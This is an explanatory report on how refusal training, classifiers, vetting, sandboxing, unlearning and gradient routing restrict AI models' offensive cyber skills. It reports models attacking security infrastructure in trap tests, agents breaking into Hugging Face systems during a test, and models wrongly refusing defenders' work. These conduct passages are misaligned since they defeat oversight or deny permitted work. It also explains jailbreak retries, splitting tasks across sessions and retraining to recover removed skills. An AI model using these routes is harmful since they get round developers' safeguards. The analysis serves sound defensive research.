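# How far access control and privilege isolation can restrict offensive cyber capabilities in AI systems

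## What is being restricted, and where a restriction can be placed

Offensive cyber capability is the ability of an AI model to find flaws in software, turn them into working attacks and break into computer systems. Language models acquired much of this capability as a by-product of getting better at writing and reasoning about code. Criminals and hostile states want it, but so do the people who maintain and protect software, so developers look for ways to allow it for some users and purposes and block it for others. They can change the model itself, by training it to refuse or by weakening the capability (model-level controls), or change the system around it, through filters, accounts, interfaces and the computing environment (system-level controls).

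### From a flaw to an intrusion

Many attacks begin with a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner does not allow. A zero-day vulnerability is one the software's maintainers do not yet know about. An N-day vulnerability is public and has a patch, but remains open on every machine whose owner has not installed the patch. Either way, the attacker needs an exploit, a working method or program that takes advantage of the flaw.

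A case from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, shows the difference between a vulnerability and an exploit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers. The vulnerability was that FreeBSD's file-sharing service copied part of an incoming message into a space with room for 96 bytes, but checked only that the data was within a 400-byte limit, so the surplus overwrote neighbouring memory. The exploit used the overwriting to make the core of the system run fragments of its own code in an order the attacker chose. This added the attacker's key to the list of keys for the root account, which has every permission. The instructions took up over 1,000 bytes and only 200 would fit at a time, so the model that wrote the exploit spread them over six messages.

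A single flaw often allows only one forbidden action, such as reading or writing a piece of protected memory. Linux places its core at a random location in memory, so an attacker who can only write to memory doesn't know where to find it. A second flaw that lets the attacker read memory reveals the location. Combining flaws like this is called chaining, and using them to gain more permissions is called privilege escalation. After taking control of one machine, the intruder looks for passwords, keys and trusted connections that give access to others (lateral movement), tries to stay unnoticed, and finally steals data, holds it to ransom or damages systems.

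Security teams call the sequence of steps in an attack a kill chain. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, companies use it to look for bottlenecks, the steps where a human attacker gets stuck and a model's help would matter most. Some intrusions don't need an exploit, since an attacker can get in with a password obtained through a deceptive email.

### Why defenders take the same steps

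Defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and they find it by the same reading and experimenting as attackers. Building an exploit also helps a maintainer with hundreds of bug reports identify which ones are urgent. In the FreeBSD case, someone reading the source code could reasonably have concluded that a standard overflow protection would stop the attack. Only the attempt to exploit the flaw showed that the protection did not apply to that piece of code. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack them, continue to privilege escalation and lateral movement to learn how far a real intruder would get.

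Even a patch helps attackers as well as defenders, because it shows where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked out 40 as potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to use them for privilege escalation succeeded.

Dual use here means that a request alone does not show its purpose. A penetration tester and an attacker may make the same request, but only the tester has target authorisation, which is the permission of the system's owner. The steps that only an attacker has reason to take, such as extortion or destruction, come late in the attack chain, when most of the technical help has already been given.

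Fuzzers are programs that bombard software with random input until it crashes. They helped attackers, as people had feared, but are now a routine part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same course in the long run, but they concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly. On that view, a restriction mainly gives defenders time to patch, which is a more modest aim than keeping the skill from attackers permanently.

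### How capable the models are

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines levels of this skill at which a model needs extra safeguards. A model rates High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by running whole operations by itself against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the finding and exploiting of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model rates Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a broad goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development for a Critical one.

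Other companies word their thresholds differently, but the Frontier Model Forum sees them converging on two situations, in which a model either enables a person with little expertise to mount a sophisticated attack or carries out the attack on its own. The frameworks cover expert, well-funded groups in much less detail, although these groups may be able to do the most harm.

AI models' scores have risen quickly on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts; Mythos Preview did so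 181 times. Engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. After several thousand scans of Linux, it had found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the system's layered defences prevented it from exploiting any of them. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to turn a flaw into a complete attack chain. The company therefore gave it first to selected defenders, under the name Project Glasswing.

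OpenAI still rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cyber capability. It reports that Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 for GPT-5.5, but could not carry out a full attack on hardened targets by itself. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra. It confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model, on September 1 and released Astra with new safeguards two days later.

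The headline result behind that rating, Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, is the weakest part of the evidence. ExploitBench tests building exploits from known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have remembered some answers. In one task, it failed with the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that. The results on new material are more persuasive. On 20 flaws disclosed after its training data ended, Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days in the process. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which the model built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that raised an ordinary user of a hardened operating system to root.

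GPT-6 Cyber, a newer model specialised for security work, followed on November 5 and also rates Critical. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) reports OpenAI's count of the model's results: 81 severe flaws in Firefox and 948 exploits on Linux. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first.

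These ratings describe what a model can do, which may be far more than a given user can get it to do. OpenAI tests for them with a version that rarely refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. It also holds that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability, a premise that system-level control depends on.

### Three questions

A control has to depend on something that someone can check. This could be what the user is requesting, who is asking and for which target, or what the system can access.

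Refusal training and classifiers both restrict a model according to what it is asked to do. Refusal training teaches the model to decline what its developer's policy forbids. Classifiers are separate programs that read requests, outputs or the model's internal activity and can block a response. Removing a skill from the model is a similar restriction, but the developer decides in advance for all users. Dual use complicates all three methods, because the same request or skill can serve attack or defence. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that good screening often depends on context, such as the user's identity and the type of target, and that attackers can split a harmful task into parts that look harmless.

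Tiered access and vetting supply some of that context. For example, OpenAI offers its specialised models for authorised security testing through a programme called Daybreak Red, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. However, a vetted tester can still use the model against a system whose owner never agreed to the test.

A developer can limit what the system can access without having to judge anyone's intentions. It can run an agent (a model that acts through software tools) in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access or passwords. It can also keep the model in-house and give users only the output, such as a list of flaws in their own code. Unlike vetting users, these limits also address the danger of a model exceeding its instructions with no malicious user involved, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face during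 a test.

| Control | What it turns on | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The request | In the model |
| Removing or locking the skill | The request, settled in advance | In the model |
| Run-time classifiers | The request and the response | Around the model |
| Tiered access | Who is asking | Around the model |
| Vetting and monitoring of users | Who is asking, and for which target | Around the model |
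| Results without access to the model | What the user can touch | Around the model |
| Isolation of the agent | What the agent can touch | Around the model |

In practice, developers combine checks on the request with checks on who is asking. For example, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

### Least privilege, and rules outside the program

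In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles for protection. One was least privilege, which means that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". For example, an airline clerk who takes reservations doesn't need to print the passenger list, so the system should not let the clerk do it. Anthropic's bug hunts with Mythos Preview followed this principle. The model received only what the job required, which was a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet.

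Saltzer and Schroeder also explain how to enforce such a rule. In their simplest design, hardware checks every memory address a program uses against two numbers that mark the bounds of the program's own area. Only a supervisor program can change the numbers. This confines the program however it behaves, even if it is faulty or malicious. They contrast this design with systems of their day that had features to prevent mistakes but nothing to stop a determined user, and say that such systems offer no security.

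Refusal is closer to those features because it depends on the same model the attacker is trying to persuade. Training can greatly improve that model's behavior. OpenAI set traps to test whether models given very hard exploit tasks would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted this in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. But OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. A network with no route to the security infrastructure would have kept both models from reaching it, provided the network had no exploitable flaw.

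That proviso matters more here than in most fields, because the barriers are software and the model they contain is good at breaking software. Astra's browser attack included an escape from the browser's sandbox. Mythos Preview found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the kind of program cloud companies use to keep customers apart, but did not manage to build a working exploit. Given this evidence, I don't think enforcement from outside the model is absolute, but it is still the firmer basis because engineers can keep a barrier small enough to inspect line by line, which they cannot do with the weights of a large model.

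Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles is to deny access by default and list what is permitted, instead of allowing everything and listing what is forbidden. Refusal training and classifiers mostly follow the forbidden-list pattern, so when they miss something, the attacker gets through and nobody may notice. A mistake in an access list or a sandbox more often locks out someone who needs access, and it is noticed when that person complains.

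### How to judge a control

The share of harmful requests that a control misses means little unless we also know the share of legitimate requests it blocks, since a model that refused everything would miss nothing. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders run into high refusal rates across the leading models. When OpenAI launched Astra, it expected more friction than it ultimately wanted, including interruptions to work with no direct connection to security.

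When malicious requests are rare, even a classifier with a low false-positive rate can block more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one request in 1,000 is malicious, and that a classifier blocks 95% of malicious requests and 1% of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 950 malicious ones and 9,990 legitimate ones.

Saltzer and Schroeder call the effort needed to defeat a control its work factor. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities. That is enough to protect against a person typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second can go through them all in under half a second. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about today's defences, arguing that measures that only make an attack tedious lose value when a model does the tedious work, while hard barriers keep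 theirs.

The work factor also affects how to interpret a refusal rate. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from refusals and developers can close accounts. OpenAI therefore also runs tests that the model passes only if it withholds harmful help in all of a given number of attacks.

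Finally, a control may depend on the user's cooperation. Asking about the purpose of a request works only if the user answers honestly, and vetting an account helps little if its owner lends out the password. A user cannot simply switch off a sandbox that the developer runs, but a sandbox that users run on their own machines guards against the model's mistakes and does nothing to stop a user who wants the attack to succeed.

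## Training the model to refuse

Refusal training teaches a model to follow a policy on which cyber requests it may help with. The developer writes the policy, collects examples of permitted and prohibited requests, rewards the model for handling them as the policy requires, and tests it on requests it has not seen before. Because this training changes the model's weights, a developer who finds that the boundary between permitted and prohibited requests is wrong usually has to train the model further to change it.

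### From a written policy to a trained refusal

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the policy for GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models, Terra and Luna. Users may get help with cybersecurity education, automating a company's security operations, and debugging. They may also get help finding vulnerabilities in code and securing applications if a person leads the work. OpenAI prohibits malicious projects, such as developing advanced malware and releasing it indiscriminately. It also prohibits dual-use research that would be especially dangerous if misused, such as long-running vulnerability research by agents and chained exploitation against live third-party systems.

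This line does not cleanly separate attack from defence. The search for a vulnerability can fall on either side of it, depending on how much of the work a person directs and whose system is the target. In July 2026, OpenAI defended its fairly permissive policy by citing tests in which its models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks on hardened targets. It concluded that broad access to dual-use skills helped defenders more than attackers. Less than two months later, Astra's Critical rating undercut the premise of that argument, and OpenAI updated the policy to better account for what agents can do.

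An agent can break the policy through a command it runs while its written reply looks harmless, so a list of forbidden questions would not be enough as training data. Since GPT-5.5, OpenAI has therefore added training environments in which the model uses tools and has to act safely as well as answer safely. It builds the newest environments from records of real cyber-related use, which makes them much more realistic than its earlier synthetic ones. The model also learns to refuse jailbreaks written by attacker models.

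The model learns through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which the company says helps them follow specific policies.

The scoring has to penalise needless refusals as well as harmful answers. OpenAI's results for biology, where it uses the same general approach, show how this balance varies between models. On a scale where 1 means the model refused no harmless requests, GPT-5.4 scored 0.696, GPT-5.5 scored 0.917 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.989. However, the safety score on the most dangerous requests fell from 0.958 for GPT-5.5 to 0.943 for Sol. Astra raised that score to 0.998 but scored slightly lower than Sol on harmless requests, at 0.978. The corresponding table for cybersecurity has only safety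 scores, so it doesn't show whether models that are safer on cyber requests also refuse more harmless ones.

### Scores on plain and disguised requests

Sol's cyber safety score was 0.981 on requests from real use and 0.998 on synthetic ones, up from 0.928 and 0.975 for GPT-5.5. These are averages on a scale from 0, for behaviour the policy clearly forbids, to 1, for behaviour that is safe and allowed. A model that answers a permitted question also scores 1, so the scores are not refusal rates.

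OpenAI split Astra's test by setting. Astra scored slightly lower than Sol in ordinary chat (0.970 against 0.983) and in the synthetic agent environments (0.992 against 0.998), but higher in the environments built from real use (0.997 against 0.985). The last setting matters most for serious attacks, which take an agent many steps, and Astra's shortfall from a perfect score there was a fifth of Sol's.

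Attackers disguise their requests, however. With the classifiers and other production safeguards switched off, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59.0% for Sol and 57.0% for GPT-5.5. Part of the gap comes from the design of the test, because the attacker models that wrote the prompts were instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, so familiarity with one attacker's tricks doesn't fully explain Astra's result. Cybersecurity was still the weakest of Astra's five categories. Astra refused over 97% of the prompts in both biology sets, and 94.7% and 98.3% in the two sets on violence.

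A model can also score well on jailbreak tests by refusing too much. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest of the GPT-6 models that OpenAI released in September, refused 87.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

### The Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate

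In August 2026, OpenAI published figures that help separate the effect of training from that of the filters around the model. Its Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate measures how often a model responds to requests for exploit chains, login bypasses, privilege escalation and other advanced techniques. One sample request is for a macOS program that gets past the system's password-store prompts and decrypts cookies saved in Chrome. OpenAI compared its general model, Sol, with two models specialised for security work. Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red are its access tiers for approved defenders.

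| Model | How users reach it | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary access, with system-level safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue, without those safeguards | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Sol completed only slightly more requests without the system-level safeguards than with them. Training alone is therefore enough to stop 98% of plainly worded requests of this kind. The comparison does not show how well the classifiers work, because the model's refusals left them little to block. To measure that, OpenAI would have to run them with a model that complies, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber.

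The pattern reverses for work closer to everyday defence, where the trained model mostly complied and the system-level safeguards did the blocking. With ordinary access, Sol completed 5% of the tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, a demonstration that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 90%. Its completion rate for simulated penetration tests rose from 8% to 66%. Astra shows the same split. Daybreak Blue raised its completion of proof-of-concept exploits from 2.4% to 92%, but even then it fully completed only 3.5% of the advanced requests. Trained refusal therefore covers openly offensive requests, but restricting much of the dual-use work depends on the system-level safeguards.

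The two lower rows of the table show that further training can undo a refusal. GPT-5.6-Cyber is Sol with additional training to improve its performance on specialised tasks and to make it refuse less. Security researchers had complained that an earlier attempt, GPT-5.5-Cyber, kept refusing requests, and it declined the Chrome cookie request that GPT-5.6-Cyber answered.

The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* interprets the jump to 95.0% as a change in compliance rather than raw ability. OpenAI's other results mostly support this reading and indicate that Sol already had most of the skill but refused to use it. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on the ExploitGym benchmark. But Sol with Daybreak Blue did best on the harder ExploitBench under its standard limit of 300 turns, and it wrote better vulnerability reports.

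The same is true of Astra, on a larger scale. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both Astra models broke through in every completed run. Anyone who can retrain the weights, whether the developer or a thief with a stolen copy, can therefore recover skills that refusal training has only covered up.

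The completion rate counts answers rather than successful attacks, and an exploit that a model writes may still fail when someone runs it. OpenAI created the measure to show how far it had reduced refusals, so the 95.0% figure is weak evidence of how useful the answers are.

More importantly, the requests were not disguised. Sol without its system-level safeguards refused 98% of them but only 59% of the jailbreak prompts. The two sets contain different requests, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much a disguise reduces refusals. A jailbreak can also leave the model almost as capable as before. With blocking turned off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, under OpenAI's best automatically discovered jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without it. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks that worked against Sol's complete safeguards.

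### Why refusals hit legitimate work

A model cannot verify from a request whether the user has target authorisation, so it also refuses legitimate work. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects defenders, using 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. All the prompts came from people doing authorised defensive work, so every refusal was a mistake.

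Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of prompts, or 291 in total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, 6.6%. Refusal rates were highest for some of the most urgent tasks. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weak points in a machine's configuration), 34.3% of those about malware analysis and 22.7% of those about vulnerability assessment. They refused no requests about log analysis, where the vocabulary rarely overlaps with that of an attack.

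Campbell and colleagues counted refusals broadly. They used software to search the answers for typical phrases, and they included vague, generic guidance and advice to consult a professional along with flat refusals. The models are also at least two generations out of date. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to refuse harmless requests in general, so the exact percentages probably do not apply to current models and deserve less attention than the pattern behind them.

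The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of other prompts. They also refused more often when students claimed authorisation by mentioning that they were on the defending team or in a sanctioned competition (21.8% of requests, compared with 11.6% otherwise). They refused 50% of prompts that had both an alarming word and a claim of authorisation, but this figure is uncertain because the published rates imply that it rests on only about ten prompts.

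Campbell and colleagues also reworded refused prompts to remove the claim of authorisation, and the refusal rate for that group of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the raw comparison because the tasks stayed the same. Some of the fall may still be chance, since a model's answers vary between runs and repeating only the refused prompts can lower the rate but not raise it.

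The models seem to react to whether a request's topic sounds harmful, rather than to its purpose. Campbell and colleagues trained a simple program to predict refusals from a numerical representation of each prompt's meaning. Given one refused and one answered prompt, it correctly picked the refused one about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version that used only alarming words and claims of authorisation managed 57%, though the comparison is a little unfair because these appeared in only about one prompt in twenty and could not help with the rest. Refused prompts also clustered together in meaning, which suggests that the models had learned a general region of harmful-sounding topics and that much defensive work falls inside it.

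Campbell and colleagues consider the effect of stated authorisation a failure and argue that models should take authorisation into account. They suggest that the claim may mark a request as sensitive, or that the models may have learned that jailbreaks often begin with a false one. If the second explanation is right, treating the claim as a warning sign is partly justified. Any attacker can type "I am authorised", so a model that accepted the claim would be easy to exploit. The students' claims were true, but nothing in the text distinguished them from false ones.

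The problem is worse for an autonomous defensive agent. A person who meets a refusal can rephrase the question or do the work by hand, but an agent may leave a compromised machine exposed and report the task complete. Its standing instructions are also likely to contain the kind of statement about its authorised role that was associated with more refusals in the competition.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighing the technical substance of a request on five dimensions: how much it contributes to an attack, how much harm could follow, how technically complex it is, how much it helps defence, and how often legitimate users need it. A routine request to harden a server should do well on these criteria even if it mentions exploits. Linder, Segal and colleagues criticise policies that ban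 whole topics or classify requests only by their offensive potential. They report that their method resolves inconsistencies in the decisions of current frontier models and lets an organisation set its own tolerance for risk.

Campbell and colleagues want models to analyse intent, while Linder and colleagues deliberately disregard stated intent. The competition data support the second approach for the many requests whose content is plainly defensive. They cannot show which approach is better for the remaining requests, where a penetration tester and a criminal need the same working exploit.

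OpenAI has since tried training a model to respect limits on its work instead of refusing it. *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the company's November 2026 model as trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. This training helps keep an agent from straying from its target during an honest test. It offers much less protection against a user who falsely names someone else's system as the authorised target.

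### Tasks split into harmless-looking parts

A refusal also depends on how much of the task the model can see. A user might ask in one session why a program crashes, in a second for a test that reproduces the crash, and in a third how the program arranges its memory. The policy permits each request as ordinary debugging, but together they cover much of the groundwork for an exploit. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. Linder and colleagues also find that existing approaches to refusal fail when users split or obscure their requests. Their own five dimensions would not obviously solve the problem, since each fragment contributes little to an attack and has many legitimate uses.

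OpenAI argues that splitting and disguising requests takes effort. It says that meaningful help with an attack requires dozens to hundreds of turns, and that if each turn needs a separate jailbreak, the model performs worse and the attacker's effort rises exponentially. It therefore focuses more on universal jailbreaks than on those that work on a single task.

The number of attempts an attacker needs rises exponentially with the number of steps only if every refusal forces them to start over. Suppose an attack has 50 steps and each disguised request has an 8.5% chance of getting through, which was Astra's failure rate on the jailbreak set. An attacker who has to start over after every refusal will practically never finish. One who can retry the refused step needs about 12 attempts per step on average, or a little under 600 in total, and that total grows only in proportion to the number of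 steps. A program can easily make 600 attempts, but they are hard to hide if they all come from a single account, so the value of a refusal depends partly on whether anyone monitors accounts for repeated attempts.

### A stricter setting for flagged accounts

OpenAI trained Astra with a second, more conservative refusal boundary that the company can switch on selectively. With this boundary on, the model refuses most of the dual-use work that the standard policy normally allows. OpenAI applies a more conservative boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk, and its monitoring systems now also examine more context for those accounts. The model can therefore answer a question from one account and refuse the same question from another, although the weights are identical.

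Monitoring outside the model assesses the account and can detect patterns, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits, that the model would miss when given only one innocent fragment. The model then applies the stricter boundary to each new request from a flagged account. OpenAI admits that account-level enforcement is coarse and that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work. A stricter boundary is milder than a ban for a defender flagged by mistake, because the account keeps its access to everything outside the dual-use area.

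Training a model to have a stricter setting is less risky than training it to have a looser one. If an attacker turned off the stricter setting, the model would fall back to its standard refusals. A hidden, more permissive setting would be a much better target, because anyone who could imitate the signal that activates it would gain the extra help. For its most permissive offering in August, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and controlled who could access it.

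OpenAI reports that Astra scored 0.977 for safe responses under the biology counterpart of the stricter boundary. This score describes the model's behaviour once the setting is on, but whether it comes on in time depends on the monitoring. An attacker who spreads the work over several new accounts may face only the standard boundary on each. An intruder who takes over a trusted defender's account may also face only the standard boundary, at least until the account's activity begins to look suspicious.

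## Removing or locking the skill inside the model

Refusal training leaves the skill in the weights, where further training can uncover it. A developer who wants a stronger guarantee can filter security material out of the training data, erase the skill from a finished model (unlearning), route it into a part of the network they can switch off, or lock it so that it works only with a valid credential. Researchers have mostly tried these methods on small models, and often on biology or medicine, where dangerous knowledge is easier to mark out than in programming.

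### Filtering the training data

Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. A developer can filter that text beforehand, using a classifier to find and remove material on an unwanted subject. An attacker who obtains the resulting model has to teach it the subject almost from scratch.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes filtering text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data, which used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. Models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on the filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

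Dropping whole documents also throws away harmless material. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. This removed as much medical knowledge as dropping whole documents did, while harming other skills less. The effect grew with model size, and the largest filtered models learned medicine as if they had been trained with about 7,000 times less computing power.

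The loss of general ability is small. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained 800-million-parameter models on general text and code plus at most one of four specialist subjects: cybersecurity, virology, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language. They scored each filtered model by its compute ratio, the fraction of an unfiltered model's training needed to predict the same text equally well. On general text, the filtered models averaged 0.99.

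The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use harmful knowledge placed in the prompt. This weakness matters a great deal for security work because public write-ups explain many exploitation techniques, and an agent with web access can look them up while it works. Filtering also takes the skill away from defenders, unless the developer pays for a second pretraining run to make a version for them.

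### Unlearning

Unlearning starts with a trained model and two collections of text, one to forget and one to keep. The developer adjusts the weights so that the model does badly on the first and no worse than before on the second. Some methods reverse the training objective on the text to forget. Others disrupt the model's internal activity when it processes that kind of text.

The standard early test was WMDP, a 2024 benchmark of hazardous knowledge. According to *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), it has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, 1,987 of them on cybersecurity. A model that guesses scores 25%. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports cutting the cyber score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from 43.1% to 26.5%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 58.9% to 58.05%. The method redirects the model's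 activity as it runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without it.

A low WMDP score can also partly reflect the loss of harmless knowledge. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters reviewed 128 of the cyber questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge, including one about which command changes a file's permissions. A model that scored 58% before the dangerous knowledge was removed should therefore score about 30% afterward, because it should guess on the dangerous questions but answer the harmless ones as well as before. The same calculation gives about 28% for Zephyr-7B. Its reported score of 26.5% is slightly lower, which could mean it lost some harmless knowledge too, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

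The bigger problem is that the knowledge can return after very little retraining. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested eight variants of one family of unlearning methods by retraining each unlearned model on five samples of the forgotten cyber material. One variant's score rose from 25.3% to 42.3%, close to the original model's 43.3%. Three stayed below 29%, so the choice of variant matters. Retraining on WMDP's biology samples could also restore cyber knowledge, which suggests that the methods had suppressed access to both subjects in a similar way and erased neither.

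Longer attacks do more damage. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known methods it covers stopped models from relearning the biology material once the attacker had tried enough learning rates. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that, on several models, the methods that looked best before retraining allowed the most removed knowledge to return afterward. Anyone who chose a method by its WMDP score alone would tend to pick one of these.

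Recovery figures can also overstate how much dangerous knowledge has returned. In one of the TRIAGE tests, reverse training had damaged Zephyr-7B so badly that its general accuracy was 26%. The retraining attack raised that to 55%, so much of the apparent return of dangerous knowledge was the repair of a broken model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing methods at the same level of forgetting. It extends an existing method to target less prominent components of the model's internal representations. This reduced how much the model relearned, although resistance to relearning was weak to begin with.

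### Routing the skill into a removable part

Unlearning is hard because training spreads a skill through the whole network. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed controlling where the skill is stored. During training, each piece of text produces a gradient, a set of small corrections to the weights. Gradient routing masks these corrections so that text on a chosen subject changes mainly one region of the network. The developer can then delete that region.

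Roland and colleagues developed this into a method called GRAM. They add a module for each restricted subject to every layer of the network. Each module is a tenth as wide as the layer's main block, the core. For an input h, the layer outputs core(h) + m₁·module₁(h) + m₂·module₂(h) + …, where each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a cybersecurity paper, the core and the cybersecurity module both run. Training always updates the module but updates the shared weights only half the time. On general text, training updates the shared weights every time and occasionally switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without one.

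Roland and colleagues found that, on average across the four subjects, this single model roughly matched the separately filtered ones in what it kept and what it lost when they switched modules off. It needed a fifth of the training computation. Four modules allow 16 combinations of permitted subjects, and switching on several at once did not make any of them worse.

When half the training data had no labels, GRAM removed subjects more thoroughly than filtering did. The compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, where lower means more thorough removal. With filtering, unlabelled security papers still train the shared weights. In GRAM, the module has already specialised in the subject and seems to absorb most of what those papers teach, although Roland and colleagues have not confirmed that explanation. The result matters for security because nobody could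 reliably label all the code that teaches something about exploitation.

A ratio of 0.60 is still far from zero. Much of the ability to predict a security paper comes from knowing English and how papers are written, and the core keeps that knowledge. The remaining gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as Roland and colleagues increased model size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM showed the same trend.

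To test recovery, Roland and colleagues retrained the models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. GRAM resisted this retraining about as well as filtering did, while the unlearning method they tried lost most of its effect. This was a weak attack compared with the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which used 600 times as much text, and Roland and colleagues expect more data to restore part of the skill. They have not tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

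Other versions of the technique have given similar results. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that one removed biology knowledge learned from Wikipedia with a better trade-off than filtering and held up under hostile retraining, though it made training somewhat less efficient. The largest experiments so far, in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), use models with 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for fine-tuning. They target unwanted behaviour learned in training, and nobody has yet shown the same for hacking skill in a frontier model.

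### Passwords and keys

A lock leaves the skill in the model but makes it available only to some users. The simplest lock is a password in the prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned a capable model to imitate a weaker one whenever the password was missing. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by further fine-tuning, without knowing the password. They wanted to learn whether an auditor could bring out a model's hidden abilities, and did not propose the lock as a safeguard.

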